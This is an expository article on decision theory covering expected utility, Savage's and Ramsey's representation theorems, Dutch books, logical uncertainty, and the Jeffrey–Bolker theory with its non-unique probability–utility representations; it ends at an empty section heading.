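# Coherent preference orderings and priors under logical and empirical uncertainty

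## Preference, probability and two kinds of uncertainty

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a machine, should choose when it cannot be certain what its choices will lead to. The theory usually starts from the agent's preferences, which specify, for any two things it could compare, which one it likes at least as much as the other. Mathematicians and philosophers have proved, in several versions since the 1920s, that an agent whose preferences fit together in certain ways behaves as if it had given every possibility two numbers, a probability for how likely it is and a utility for how much the agent wants it. The probabilities may concern the weather, the next card in a deck or mathematics. The standard theory has a serious gap when they concern mathematics, because it leaves no room for an agent that has not yet worked out everything that follows from what it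 knows.

### Preference orderings and expected utility

A preference ordering is a relation that describes how an agent compares pairs of options. A ≿ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B that it likes A strictly more, and A ∼ B that it is indifferent. Most of the theory uses two conditions, completeness and transitivity. An ordering is complete if the agent can compare any two options, so that A ≿ B or B ≿ A or both. It is transitive if A ≿ C whenever A ≿ B and B ≿ C. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay on the reasons for using expected utility, gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No scores for the three toppings can match those preferences, because onions would need a higher score than themselves.

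Preference in this sense is the agent's ranking of options given its current beliefs and desires. This can differ from what the agent would choose if offered those options, because the offer would give it new information. *Preference*, a textbook chapter on measuring utility, illustrates this with a bizarre gamble that brings peace to Syria if the number of stars is even and gives the agent the ability to play the piano if it is odd. An agent that really received this offer would learn that one of the two outcomes was going to happen.

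An ordering of outcomes does little to determine their utilities. If an agent ranks tea above coffee and coffee above milk, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit its preferences, and so do 100, 0 and −8. In the early 20th century, ordinalist economists such as Vilfredo Pareto therefore held that utility had no meaning beyond the order. This posed a problem for the main rule of decision theory, which is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

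Take an agent that is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.3. It gives a utility of 10 to a dry day without the umbrella, 8 to a dry day with it, 6 to rain with it and 0 to rain without it. Then:

EU(carry) = 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4

EU(leave) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0

The agent should carry the umbrella. If the 8 is changed to a 5 and the 6 to a 4, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but carrying is worth only 4.7 and the agent should leave the umbrella at home. Doubling all the original utilities and adding 3 does not change the decision (17.8 against 17.0). The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter, while the unit and the zero are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

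### Getting the numbers out of preferences

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered the ordinalists by looking at preferences among lotteries, whose prizes have known probabilities. Suppose an agent prefers b to c and c to a, and set the utility of a at 0 and that of b at 1. If the agent is indifferent between having c for certain and a lottery with a 1/5 chance of b and a 4/5 chance of a, then c has utility 1/5. For this method to work for every prize, the ordering of lotteries must meet certain conditions. It must be complete and transitive. It must also be continuous, meaning that if A ≻ B ≻ C, then A with a small enough chance of C mixed in is still better than B, and C with a small enough chance of A mixed in is still worse than B. It must satisfy independence, meaning that if A ≿ B, then a lottery that yields A with some probability and C otherwise is at least as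 good as one that yields B with that probability and C otherwise. Finally, the agent must be indifferent between a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries and a simple lottery with the same final probabilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an ordering meets these conditions if and only if it ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from its unit and zero.

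Real people do not always meet these conditions. In an experiment that *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* recounts in adapted form, most subjects prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first preceded by a coin toss, where heads means getting nothing. No utility function fits both answers. The first preference means that U($1m) > 0.9 U($5m) + 0.1 U($0). Halving both sides and adding 0.5 U($0) to each gives 0.5 U($1m) + 0.5 U($0) > 0.45 U($5m) + 0.55 U($0), which is a preference for the 50% chance of $1 million. The essay treats this pattern, which economists call the Allais paradox, as a mistake by the subjects, but one can also take it as a reason to doubt the independence axiom.

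Most decisions do not come with probabilities printed on them. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already shown in 1926 how to recover these from preferences as well. Ramsey began with a proposition (anything that can be true or false) that the agent does not care about and treats like a fair coin, and used gambles on it to measure utilities. With the utilities in hand, take any other proposition X and look for prizes a, b and c such that the agent is indifferent between a for certain and a gamble that pays b if X is true and c if X is false. The two options must have equal expected utility, and so

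P(X) = (U(a) − U(c)) / (U(b) − U(c)).

If X is rain tomorrow, and b has utility 1, c has utility 0 and a has utility 0.3, then the agent's probability for rain is 0.3, even if the agent has never had a number in mind.

The statistician Leonard Savage developed this idea into what became the standard theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage's agent ranks acts, which are functions that assign a consequence, such as staying dry, to each state of the world, such as rain. The agent has to rank every such function, including those that nobody could perform. Savage's theorem shows that if the ordering meets certain axioms, there is exactly one probability over states, and a utility over consequences that is unique apart from unit and zero, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces the result to two earlier strands.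 Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had obtained probabilities from bets by taking the value of money for granted, and von Neumann and Morgenstern had obtained utilities from preferences, whereas Savage derived both at once. According to *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg paradox, and the debate on subjective probabilities*, a historical article, this persuaded economists that their theory of rational choice covered uncertainty as well as certainty.

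How much the theorem proves about rationality depends on its axioms, and *Preference* says that some of Savage's cannot seriously be regarded as requirements of rationality. The same is true of some of Ramsey's. His method fails for an agent that has no proposition it treats like a fair coin, and it is hard to see why such an agent would be irrational.

### Dutch books

De Finetti's argument is simpler. Suppose an agent names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and a price for another that pays $1 if it does not, and will buy or sell either ticket at its price. If the agent names 60 cents for rain and 70 cents for no rain, a bookie can sell it both tickets for $1.30. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent loses 30 cents whether or not it rains. If the agent names 30 cents and 50 cents, the bookie can buy both tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1, so the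 agent loses 20 cents. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose the agent money whatever happens.

The agent in this example is safe only if its two prices add up to $1. In general, as Ramsey and de Finetti showed, an agent is safe from Dutch books if and only if its prices obey the axioms of probability. These require that no price is negative, that a bet on a certainty costs the full dollar, and that the price of "A or B" is the sum of the two prices when A and B cannot both be true. Degrees of belief that obey these axioms are called coherent. The set-up is artificial, since real bookmakers do not buy and sell at the same price and people may mind losing a dollar more than they like gaining one. It also covers only prices for bets, and it is harder to prove from sure loss that a whole preference ordering must be coherent.

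Coherence does little to determine how likely an agent should think rain is. For bets that pay $1, prices of 30 cents on rain and 70 cents on no rain are coherent, and so are prices of 95 and 5 cents. If two coherent agents with the same evidence disagree, it is because they have different priors, which are the probabilities they started with before learning anything from observation or computation.

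### Rain and a digit of π

Suppose the agent also bets on whether the millionth digit of π is a 7. It has not calculated the digit and has no reason to favour any of the ten candidates, so it prices a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 at 10 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it is not at 90 cents. These prices add up to $1, as they should.

The agent's bet about tomorrow involves empirical uncertainty, which it can resolve by observing what happens. Its bet about π involves logical uncertainty. The agent already accepts the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic, which together fix every digit, but it does not know everything that follows from them. It can resolve this uncertainty by computation, without observing anything new.

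An agent with fully coherent beliefs cannot price the ticket on a 7 at ten cents, even though that looks like the right price. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, because P(B) is P(A) plus the probability of "B and not A", which cannot be negative. If the digit is a 7, arithmetic proves that it is, so the claim follows from anything the agent accepts, including 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that is certain of 1 + 1 = 2 must then be just as certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to the opposite claim, and the probability of a 7 must be zero. The only coherent probabilities are therefore 1 and 0, and the agent must already know whether the digit is a 7 to choose the correct one.

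The same thing happens when the agent bets on a digit of π against a bookie who has calculated it. If the digit is not a 7, the bookie sells the agent the first ticket, which pays a dollar if the digit is a 7, and the agent loses 10 cents. If it is a 7, the bookie buys the ticket for 10 cents and collects a dollar. The loss is sure, although the agent cannot see that it is, because a ticket on a false claim about π pays in no possible circumstances. A bookie with a better weather forecast would also come out ahead, but a ticket on rain would pay in some possible weather. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that the bookie needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks. To be safe from every such bookie, an agent needs logical omniscience, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

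This difficulty was known by 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good used the same example in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. Nobody had yet calculated the millionth digit, and Good thought it natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to put the probability of a 7 at about 1/10. He conceded that his own theory, like most others, ruled this out, and suggested requiring two equivalent propositions to have the same probability only once "you have seen" that they are equivalent. He thought the problem mattered in practice, since chess players and applied mathematicians often rely on a claim they have not proved because it is very likely true. His change lets the agent price the bet at 10 cents, but it also allows a price of 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that proposals of this type leave open what the probability should be before a proof is found. Their own proposal,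 the logical inductor, only has to avoid exploitation by traders with limited computing power.

Some philosophers keep logical omniscience as part of the ideal of rationality, and others would weaken the axioms. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the ideal with Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses will produce. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about cannot be like this, because it is smaller than that world and has no room for a complete model of it.

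Many older papers illustrate logical uncertainty with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It was unsettled until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day. A logically omniscient reasoner who accepted the same axioms would have been certain of the hypothesis all along. Digits of π are a more durable example, since there will always be some that nobody has calculated.

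Coherence allows almost any probability for rain but only 0 or 1 for the digit, and the agent cannot tell which of the two is correct. This raises the question of which preference orderings are coherent, meaning that they can be represented as maximizing expected utility for at least one probability and utility function. It also raises the question of which priors should underlie those orderings when the agent is unsure about the world, mathematics, or both.

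## Ranking propositions in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Savage's theorem applies to an agent that ranks acts. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in which the agent ranks propositions instead. "It rains tomorrow", "I carry an umbrella" and "I get wet" all belong to a single ordering, and the agent has a probability and a utility for each. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and explained how they bear on Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

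### Why Jeffrey gave up Savage's acts

Savage's requirement that the agent rank every function from states to consequences is known as the rectangular field assumption. Herrmann (2023) points out in *Naturalizing Decision Theory* that with only ten states and ten consequences, there are already ten billion acts to rank. The agent must even rank impossible acts, such as Jeffrey's example of a gamble that leads to nuclear war next week if a coin lands heads and to fine weather if it lands tails. To take this offer seriously, an agent would have to believe that someone can start wars and control the weather with a coin. This would change its beliefs about the causes of war and weather, the same beliefs that its preferences were supposed to reveal.

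Savage's theory also restricts how an agent can describe a decision. According to Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015), an act must lead to a definite consequence in each state, that consequence must be equally desirable whichever state it occurs in, and the states must be independent of the act. Buying health insurance can easily break these rules. Money may be worth more to someone who is ill, because they have to pay for services they used to provide for themselves. To make a consequence equally desirable in every state, the agent would have to describe it in enough detail to cover the help it can expect from friends, the state and charities. Insurance may also make people less careful about their health, which would make the states depend on the act. Bradley argues that meeting all the conditions at once is very difficult, because coarse descriptions of consequences help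 with the first condition and detailed ones help with the second.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses an objection to the idea of a consequence. One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. How good the swim is depends on whether the swimmer gets cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on whether the swimmer drowns, so the value of the supposed consequence still depends on probabilities. Broome thinks this objection is strong but perhaps not conclusive, since complete descriptions of possible worlds might serve as consequences.

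### The desirability of a proposition

Jeffrey's theory has no need for final consequences. If A and B are incompatible, meaning that they cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is

U(A or B) = (P(A) U(A) + P(B) U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The denominator is the probability of "A or B", so the formula weights the utility of each alternative by its probability given "A or B". Jeffrey calls the resulting value desirability. It measures how good the news would be to the agent that the proposition is true.

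Suppose an agent thinks it will go swimming with probability 0.5. This divides into a probability of 0.45 that it swims without cramp, which has utility 10, and 0.05 that it swims and gets cramp, which has utility −10. The desirability of the swim is then

(0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10)) / 0.5 = 8.

The −10 is itself an average. If the agent assigns probability 0.005 to swimming, getting cramp and drowning (utility −100), and 0.045 to swimming, getting cramp and surviving (utility 0), then swimming with cramp has desirability (−0.5 + 0) / 0.05 = −10. The agent could keep dividing the possibilities in this way without changing the desirability of the swim.

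Unlike the outcomes of a gamble, the parts of a disjunction keep the probabilities that the agent already gives them, so an agent can prefer A to B and yet prefer "B or C" to "A or C". Herrmann's example compares fine weather next week with a parcel containing a billion Canadian dollars. Suppose that the parcel has utility 100 and a probability of one in a million, fine weather has utility 10 and probability 0.5, nuclear war has utility −1,000 and probability 0.01, and no two of them can occur together. The agent prefers the parcel to fine weather. But "war or fine weather" has a utility of about −10, because it most likely means fine weather, while "war or the parcel" has a utility of almost −1,000, because it almost certainly means war. The independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern rules out such a reversal for lotteries, where the chance of war would be the same in both options.

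### Bolker's axioms

Bolker's first axiom requires the preference ordering to be complete and transitive over every proposition in the agent's collection except the contradiction, which is false in every possible world.

The second condition is that the collection of propositions must be a complete atomless Boolean algebra. A Boolean algebra contains "not A" whenever it contains A, and "A or B" and "A and B" whenever it contains A and B. It is complete if every set of its propositions, even an infinite one, has a disjunction in the algebra. (This is unrelated to the completeness of the ordering.) It is atomless if every proposition except the contradiction can be divided into two incompatible propositions, neither of which is a contradiction, as the swim with cramp was above. No proposition can therefore describe a single possible world in full detail. For example, suppose a dart lands somewhere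 on a line from 0 to 1, and there is a proposition for every region of the line that has some length. Regions that differ only by a set of zero length count as the same proposition.

The averaging axiom is central to the theory. It applies to any two incompatible propositions A and B. If A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B. If A ∼ B, the agent must also be indifferent between each of them and "A or B".

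Impartiality takes more explaining. Its purpose is to let the ordering reveal whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose that A, B and C are incompatible with one another, that A and B both have utility 1, and that C has utility 0 and probability 0.2. If A and B both have probability 0.2, then "A or C" is worth

(0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.4 = 0.5,

and so is "B or C". If B has probability 0.4 instead, "B or C" is worth

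(0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.6 ≈ 0.67,

and the agent prefers it to "A or C". Someone who knew only the agent's ordering could infer that B is more probable than A, because B does more to make up for the bad alternative C.

The result should not depend on which third proposition one uses. Take a proposition D, incompatible with the others, with utility 3 and probability 0.1. When B has probability 0.4, "A or D" is worth about 1.67 and "B or D" is worth 1.4. The preference is now reversed, because B lowers the average more than A does, but it again shows that B is more probable. The impartiality axiom requires this agreement. If A ∼ B, and "A or C" ∼ "B or C" for some C that is incompatible with both and not ranked level with them, then "A or D" ∼ "B or D" for every D that is incompatible with both.

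The last axiom is continuity. Suppose each proposition in an infinite sequence implies the next, and A is the disjunction of them all. If B ≻ A ≻ C, then from some point on every proposition in the sequence must also rank between B and C. The same must hold when each proposition is instead implied by the next and A is the conjunction of them all.

### The existence theorem

Bolker's existence theorem states that if an ordering meets all these conditions, there is a probability P and a function v such that

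A ≿ B if and only if v(A) / P(A) ≥ v(B) / P(B).

The function v is a signed measure, so it can be negative, and v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B) when A and B are incompatible. Desirability is U(A) = v(A) / P(A), so v(A) = P(A) U(A), and Jeffrey's formula follows because v and P are both additive. In the swimming example, v is 4.5 for the swim without cramp and −0.5 for the swim with cramp. The total is 4, and dividing it by the probability of swimming, 0.5, gives a desirability of 8. The ordering is therefore coherent, but unlike in Savage's theorem, more than one probability function may represent it.

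In a 1998 talk, also called *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker described what averaging and impartiality each contribute. For every proposition A and number x, let J(x, A) be negative if the desirability of A is above x, zero if it is x, and positive if it is below x. An ordering has the averaging property if it comes from a J that increases with x and adds up over incompatible propositions. For example, if A and B are incompatible and have desirabilities 8 and 3, then J(8, A or B) is zero plus a positive number, and J(3, A or B) is a negative number plus zero, so J(x, A or B) must reach zero between 3 and 8.

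Impartiality adds only that J(x, A) has the form x P(A) − v(A). For the swim this is 0.5x − 4, which is zero at x = 8. Without impartiality, a proposition's weight in an average could vary with the desirability of the alternatives, and no single number could serve as its probability. Bolker compared the axiom to the parallel postulate, which is necessary for Euclidean geometry but not for other consistent geometries.

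### An agent that is part of its world

Herrmann prefers Jeffrey's theory to Savage's because it better suits an agent that sees itself as part of nature. This view, which Herrmann calls first-person naturalism and which is also called subjective naturalism, has two requirements. The richness requirement is that a model of the agent should include everything the agent reasons about, including its own acts and beliefs. The austerity requirement is that the model should include only what the agent considers possible, so a model of someone who believes in magic may include magic.

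In Savage's theory, the agent assigns probabilities to states but not to its own acts, and the rectangular field assumption makes it rank acts that it considers impossible. Jeffrey's theory avoids both problems. It treats "I will carry an umbrella" as a proposition like any other, with a probability and a desirability. The agent has to rank only what it can form from its propositions with "and", "or" and "not". It may have to rank "war or fine weather", but it need not imagine a coin toss that would cause one or the other.

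A defender of Savage could reply that his states and acts are abstract sets, so a theorist can put facts about the agent into the states. This would make the framework somewhat richer, but it would keep the rectangular field assumption. Jeffrey's theory is also very demanding, since his agent has to rank an infinite and highly structured collection of propositions.

Austerity has a problem with events of probability zero. Averaging rules them out, because if P(B) were 0, "A or B" would be worth as much as A, even when A ≻ B. Broome reports Bolker's response that the agent can leave such propositions out. But events of probability zero can still happen. In the usual model of a dart thrown at a line, every point has probability zero, yet the dart has to land on one. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, add that events of probability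 zero matter in game theory and in decisions that unfold over time. A player may need to plan for a move that they are certain their opponent will not make.

Richness becomes difficult when a proposition contains a word like "today". Suppose an agent chooses one of two envelopes on each of seven days and forgets its choice every night. On the first day, $100 is in a randomly chosen envelope, and on every later day it is in the envelope that the agent did not choose the day before. If the agent cannot randomize, it will choose the same envelope every day, so it can win only on the first day. But if it thinks that the money is in envelope 1 today with probability 1/2, regardless of which envelope it chooses, it will expect to win $350 over the week by always choosing envelope 1, when the correct expectation is $50.

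Jeffrey's theory can avoid this mistake because it lets the agent's choice count as evidence. Given that the agent chooses envelope 1, the probability that the money is there is only 1/14 (the 1/7 chance that today is the first day, multiplied by 1/2). The same is true of envelope 2. But "today is the first day" is true on one day of the week and false on the others, and Bolker's axioms do not specify how to treat such a claim as a proposition. The agent also needs a theory of beliefs about its own place in time.

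### Which axioms does rationality require?

Averaging has the best claim to be a requirement of rationality. *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) bases it on the idea that nothing can be better than the best way it could come about or worse than the worst. Another argument is that an agent that violates averaging can be led into a sure loss.

The conditions on the algebra look like structural axioms, which are there to make the proof work. Someone is not irrational just because they consider only a few dozen propositions and cannot divide them further. Continuity is also hard to defend without assuming that numbers represent the preferences. Bradley likewise assumes that the ordering is complete but does not regard completeness as a principle of rationality.

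The reason for accepting impartiality is that a disjunction's utility is an average weighted by probability, but this is what the theorem is meant to establish. Broome concedes this and replies that Savage has the same problem. To test whether two events are equally probable, Savage asks whether the agent minds which of them brings the better of two prizes, and his fourth postulate requires the answer to be the same for every pair of unequal prizes. This requirement too makes sense only if the agent already weighs prizes by probability. Broome's reply shows that Jeffrey's theory is no worse than Savage's in this respect, but it gives no independent reason to accept impartiality.

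### Other sets of axioms

Bolker's axioms are sufficient for a representation but not necessary. A finite algebra with a probability and a utility has a coherent ordering, even though it is not atomless as Bolker requires. Domotor (1978), in *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities*, therefore looked for necessary and sufficient conditions. These apply to finite algebras and allow infinitely small probabilities and utilities. However, Domotor's main axiom comes close to restating, in terms of preferences, that suitable probabilities and utilities exist, so it is hard to see why a rational agent should satisfy it unless one already accepts Jeffrey's theory. A finite ordering also leaves the probabilities and utilities largely undetermined. If an agent considers only rain and no rain, and prefers no rain, every probability of rain between 0 and 1 fits that preference.

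*Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler 2019) puts consequences back into the theory. In its example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal and cares only whether the editors accept it, reject it or ask for a revision. She may still hope that Alice will handle the paper rather than Bob, because Alice is more likely to accept it, but she values acceptance by Alice no more than acceptance in general. Samet and Schmeidler use this to identify consequences from the preference ordering. A consequence is an event that is exactly as desirable as every more specific version of it, but not as every less specific one. Their seven axioms are necessary and sufficient for a representation by conditional expected utility, and they allow events of probability zero. They still need a condition like impartiality, and they require that one can divide the possibilities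 into events small enough to make no difference to a given strict preference.

Bradley's unified theory includes both Jeffrey's propositions and something like Savage's acts. It adds conditional prospects such as "if it rains, I get soaked", and treats an act as a conjunction of them. Suppose rain has probability 0.3, getting soaked in the rain has utility 0 and a dry day has utility 10. The prospect "if it rains, I get soaked, and if it does not, I have a dry day" is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, as in Savage's theory. Suppose also that the agent will probably carry an umbrella if it rains, so the probability of rain and a soaking is only 0.1. The disjunction "it rains and I get soaked, or I have a dry day" is then worth (0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 10) / 0.8 = 8.75, as in Jeffrey's theory. The two formulas are compatible because they apply to different prospects.

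The unified theory yields a unique probability without using impartiality. Instead, Bradley assumes many neutral propositions, which the agent does not care about and some of which it considers as likely as not. They serve the same purpose as Ramsey's coin-like proposition and are open to the same objection. Bradley also sets the probability of "if X then Y" equal to the probability of Y given X. Results by the philosopher David Lewis and others show that this equality can hold only in trivial cases if conditionals obey the ordinary Boolean rules, so Bradley gives up some of those rules.

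Mongin and Baccelli doubt that Jeffrey's theory can serve as a general foundation for decision theory. They object that there is essentially only one complete atomless Boolean algebra, the one in the dart example, which limits where Bolker's theorem applies. Savage's theorem also needs infinitely many states, but economists have alternatives to it that work with finitely many. Bolker's theorem has finite versions too, but they do not show how far the ordering determines the numbers. Mongin and Baccelli also argue that treating states, acts and consequences alike does not solve Savage's difficulties, because a solution would have to distinguish between the three.

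These objections count most against the claim that Bolker's axioms are weaker than Savage's. The averaging axiom is weaker than independence, but Bolker's axioms place severe demands on the algebra of propositions. Jeffrey's formula is less affected, since anyone can accept it together with the axioms of probability and apply it to a finite set of propositions. They would then lack a derivation of the probabilities and desirabilities from preferences.

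### From ranking to choosing

So far the theory describes how an agent ranks propositions, but not how it chooses an act. The obvious rule is to choose the available act with the highest desirability. This is evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey originally proposed.

Broome discusses a well-known difficulty for this rule. You and your twin must each act nice or nasty without knowing what the other will do. If both act nice, each gets 5, and if both act nasty, each gets 1. If only one acts nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. You care only about your own payoff, but the two of you think alike. If the probability that your twin does the same as you is 0.9, whichever you do, then

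U(nice) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

U(nasty) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

The evidential rule therefore recommends acting nice, as it does whenever this probability is above 7/11. But your choice doesn't affect your twin's, and you get more by acting nasty whatever your twin does. Causal decision theory weights outcomes by how likely an act is to cause them. If your twin acts nice with probability q regardless of what you do, acting nasty is worth 1 + 6q and acting nice is worth only 5q.

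Broome accepts that acting nice is the wrong choice but defends the ranking as a theory of value. Learning that you were going to act nice would be good news, since your twin would probably do so too. One can therefore use Jeffrey's framework to represent an agent's beliefs and values and still reject the evidential rule. A causal theorist can keep the algebra and replace the conditional probabilities with probabilities of what each act would cause. Savage's framework does not guarantee a causal rule either. Joyce (1999) explains that it yields one if the agent is certain what each act would lead to in each state and that the states do not depend on the act.

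Both rules also require a list of available acts. Jeffrey's algebra contains "I carry an umbrella" and "it rains", but nothing in it indicates that the agent can decide only the first. Herrmann considers this a gap in the theory's richness, since working out one's options is part of reasoning about oneself. He proposes that an agent takes itself to control a set of alternatives if its probabilities for them follow their desirability, so that it expects the better alternatives to happen because they are better.

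## Why one ordering fits many pairs of probability and utility

Savage's theorem yields exactly one probability function for a coherent agent, but Bolker's does not. If one pair of a probability and a utility represents an ordering of propositions, infinitely many other pairs usually represent it equally well, and these pairs assign different probabilities to the same propositions. An agent that thinks clouds and storms are equally likely can therefore rank every proposition in the same order as an agent that thinks clouds are more likely.

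### Two measures in place of a probability and a utility

In Bolker's theorem, the desirability of A is v(A)/P(A), where v(A) is P(A) multiplied by U(A). If the utilities have a lower bound, one can choose their unit and zero so that they are all positive and the tautology, the proposition that is true in every possible world, has a desirability of 1. The function v is then never negative, it adds up over incompatible propositions, and its value for the tautology is 1. In other words, it obeys the axioms of probability. With Q as its new name, expected utility becomes a ratio of two probabilities:

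U(A) = Q(A) / P(A).

Bolker had studied such ratios as pure mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966).

The agent also updates both measures on evidence in the same way. Once the agent learns B, the desirability of A is Q(A and B)/P(A and B), which was already the desirability of "A and B". Two agents with the same ordering will therefore still share an ordering after the same observation, even if they started with different probabilities.

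Since P and Q play such similar roles, one can mix them. For any α and β between 0 and 1, let

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q

Q′ = (1 − β)P + βQ.

Dividing the second line by the first gives the new utility, U′ = (1 − β + βU) / (α + (1 − α)U). Suppose A has utility x and B has a lower utility y. Subtracting B's new utility from A's gives a fraction with a positive denominator and the numerator (αβ − (1 − α)(1 − β))(x − y), which simplifies to (α + β − 1)(x − y). The ordering therefore stays the same if and only if α + β is greater than 1. If the sum is 1, P′ and Q′ are the same and the agent is indifferent between everything. If it is less than 1, the ordering reverses. For example, setting α and β to 0 swaps P and Q and replaces each utility with its reciprocal.

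The table shows what happens to an agent's views about tomorrow's weather when α and β are both 0.8.

| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.56 | 1.32 |
| Sun or cloud | 0.75 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| Sun or storm | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| Sun, cloud or storm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cloud | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Cloud or storm | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
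| Storm | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

Both utility columns fall from top to bottom, so the ordering is the same. The new probabilities are higher for the better outcomes, but the new utilities are closer together, which compensates.

### Propositions as arrows

It is easier to see which changes are possible if each proposition is drawn as an arrow from the origin, with P on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis. The slope of the arrow is the proposition's desirability. If A and B are incompatible, adding their arrows tip to tail gives the arrow for "A or B". This arrow always points between the other two, as the averaging axiom requires. Of any two propositions, the agent prefers the one whose arrow points further anticlockwise.

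The agent's preferences depend only on the order of these directions. One can stretch, slant or rotate the whole drawing without changing that order, although a mirror image would reverse it. The arrows must also stay to the right of the vertical axis, because probabilities cannot be negative.

Bolker's uniqueness theorem, which Broome states in full, establishes that there are no other possibilities when the propositions form a complete atomless Boolean algebra. Two pairs represent the same ordering if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

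U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

P′ = P(cU + d),

where ad − bc is positive, cU + d is positive for every proposition, and cU + d equals 1 for the tautology so that the probabilities still add up to 1. It is easy to check that these changes preserve the ordering, since

U′(A) − U′(B) = (ad − bc)(U(A) − U(B)) / ((cU(A) + d)(cU(B) + d)),

and everything on the right except U(A) − U(B) is positive.

If c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the unit and zero of utility change. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), which uses Jeffrey's framework to model agents that refine their values, mentions only this case when it describes how far the theorem determines utility. If c is positive, desirable propositions become more probable relative to undesirable ones, and if c is negative, they become less probable. The probabilities of two equally desirable propositions are always multiplied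 by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. This is why the impartiality axiom can test for equal probability only among propositions that the agent ranks equally.

### A choice between two paths

Rotating the drawing can change what an agent's acts seem to indicate about the world. Suppose a hiker must take the left or the right path without knowing which of two worlds they are in. In World 1, the left path leads to a warm hut (utility 1) and the right path to a cliff (−1). In World 2, the left path leads to a bog (−0.5) and the right path to a simple shelter (0.5). The hiker gives each combination of world and path a probability of 1/4.

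Rotating every arrow anticlockwise by 30 degrees, which some writers call a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, gives the new coordinates P cos 30° − v sin 30° and P sin 30° + v cos 30°. For the hut, P and v are both 0.25, so the new coordinates are about 0.092 and 0.342, and dividing the second by the first gives a utility of 3.73. The four new probabilities add up to 0.866, so we divide both coordinates of each arrow by 0.866 to make the probabilities sum to 1, which leaves the utilities unchanged.

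| World and path | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, left | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| World 1, right | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
| World 2, left | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| World 2, right | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.178 | 1.51 |

The hiker goes left both before and after the rotation. Left is worth 0.25 and right −0.25 before it, and left is worth 0.97 and right 0.29 after it. But the reasons for going left look very different. Before the rotation, the choice of path is no evidence about which world the hiker is in. Afterward, World 1 has a probability of 25% if the hiker goes left and 69% if the hiker goes right, so each path is evidence for the world in which it is the wrong choice. Larger stakes make up for this, as the gap in utility between the two paths grows from 2 to 4 in World 1 and from 1 to about 1.45 in World 2.

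The two pairs always lead to the same choice if the hiker picks the path with the higher desirability, but a causal decision theorist might not treat them as equivalent. Suppose that in World 1 left is worth 0 and right is worth −1, while in World 2 left is worth 0.2 and right is worth 1, again with a probability of 1/4 for each combination. Both evidential and causal decision theory recommend going left. We then multiply each probability by 1 − 0.5U, rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and replace each utility with U/(1 − 0.5U). Left still has the higher desirability. But World 1 now has a probability of 0.64, and a causal theorist who holds this fixed for both paths will value left at 0.08 and right at 0.29, and so will go right. The ordering of propositions therefore does not determine what a causal theorist should do, unless something else fixes the probabilities.

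### When the probability is unique

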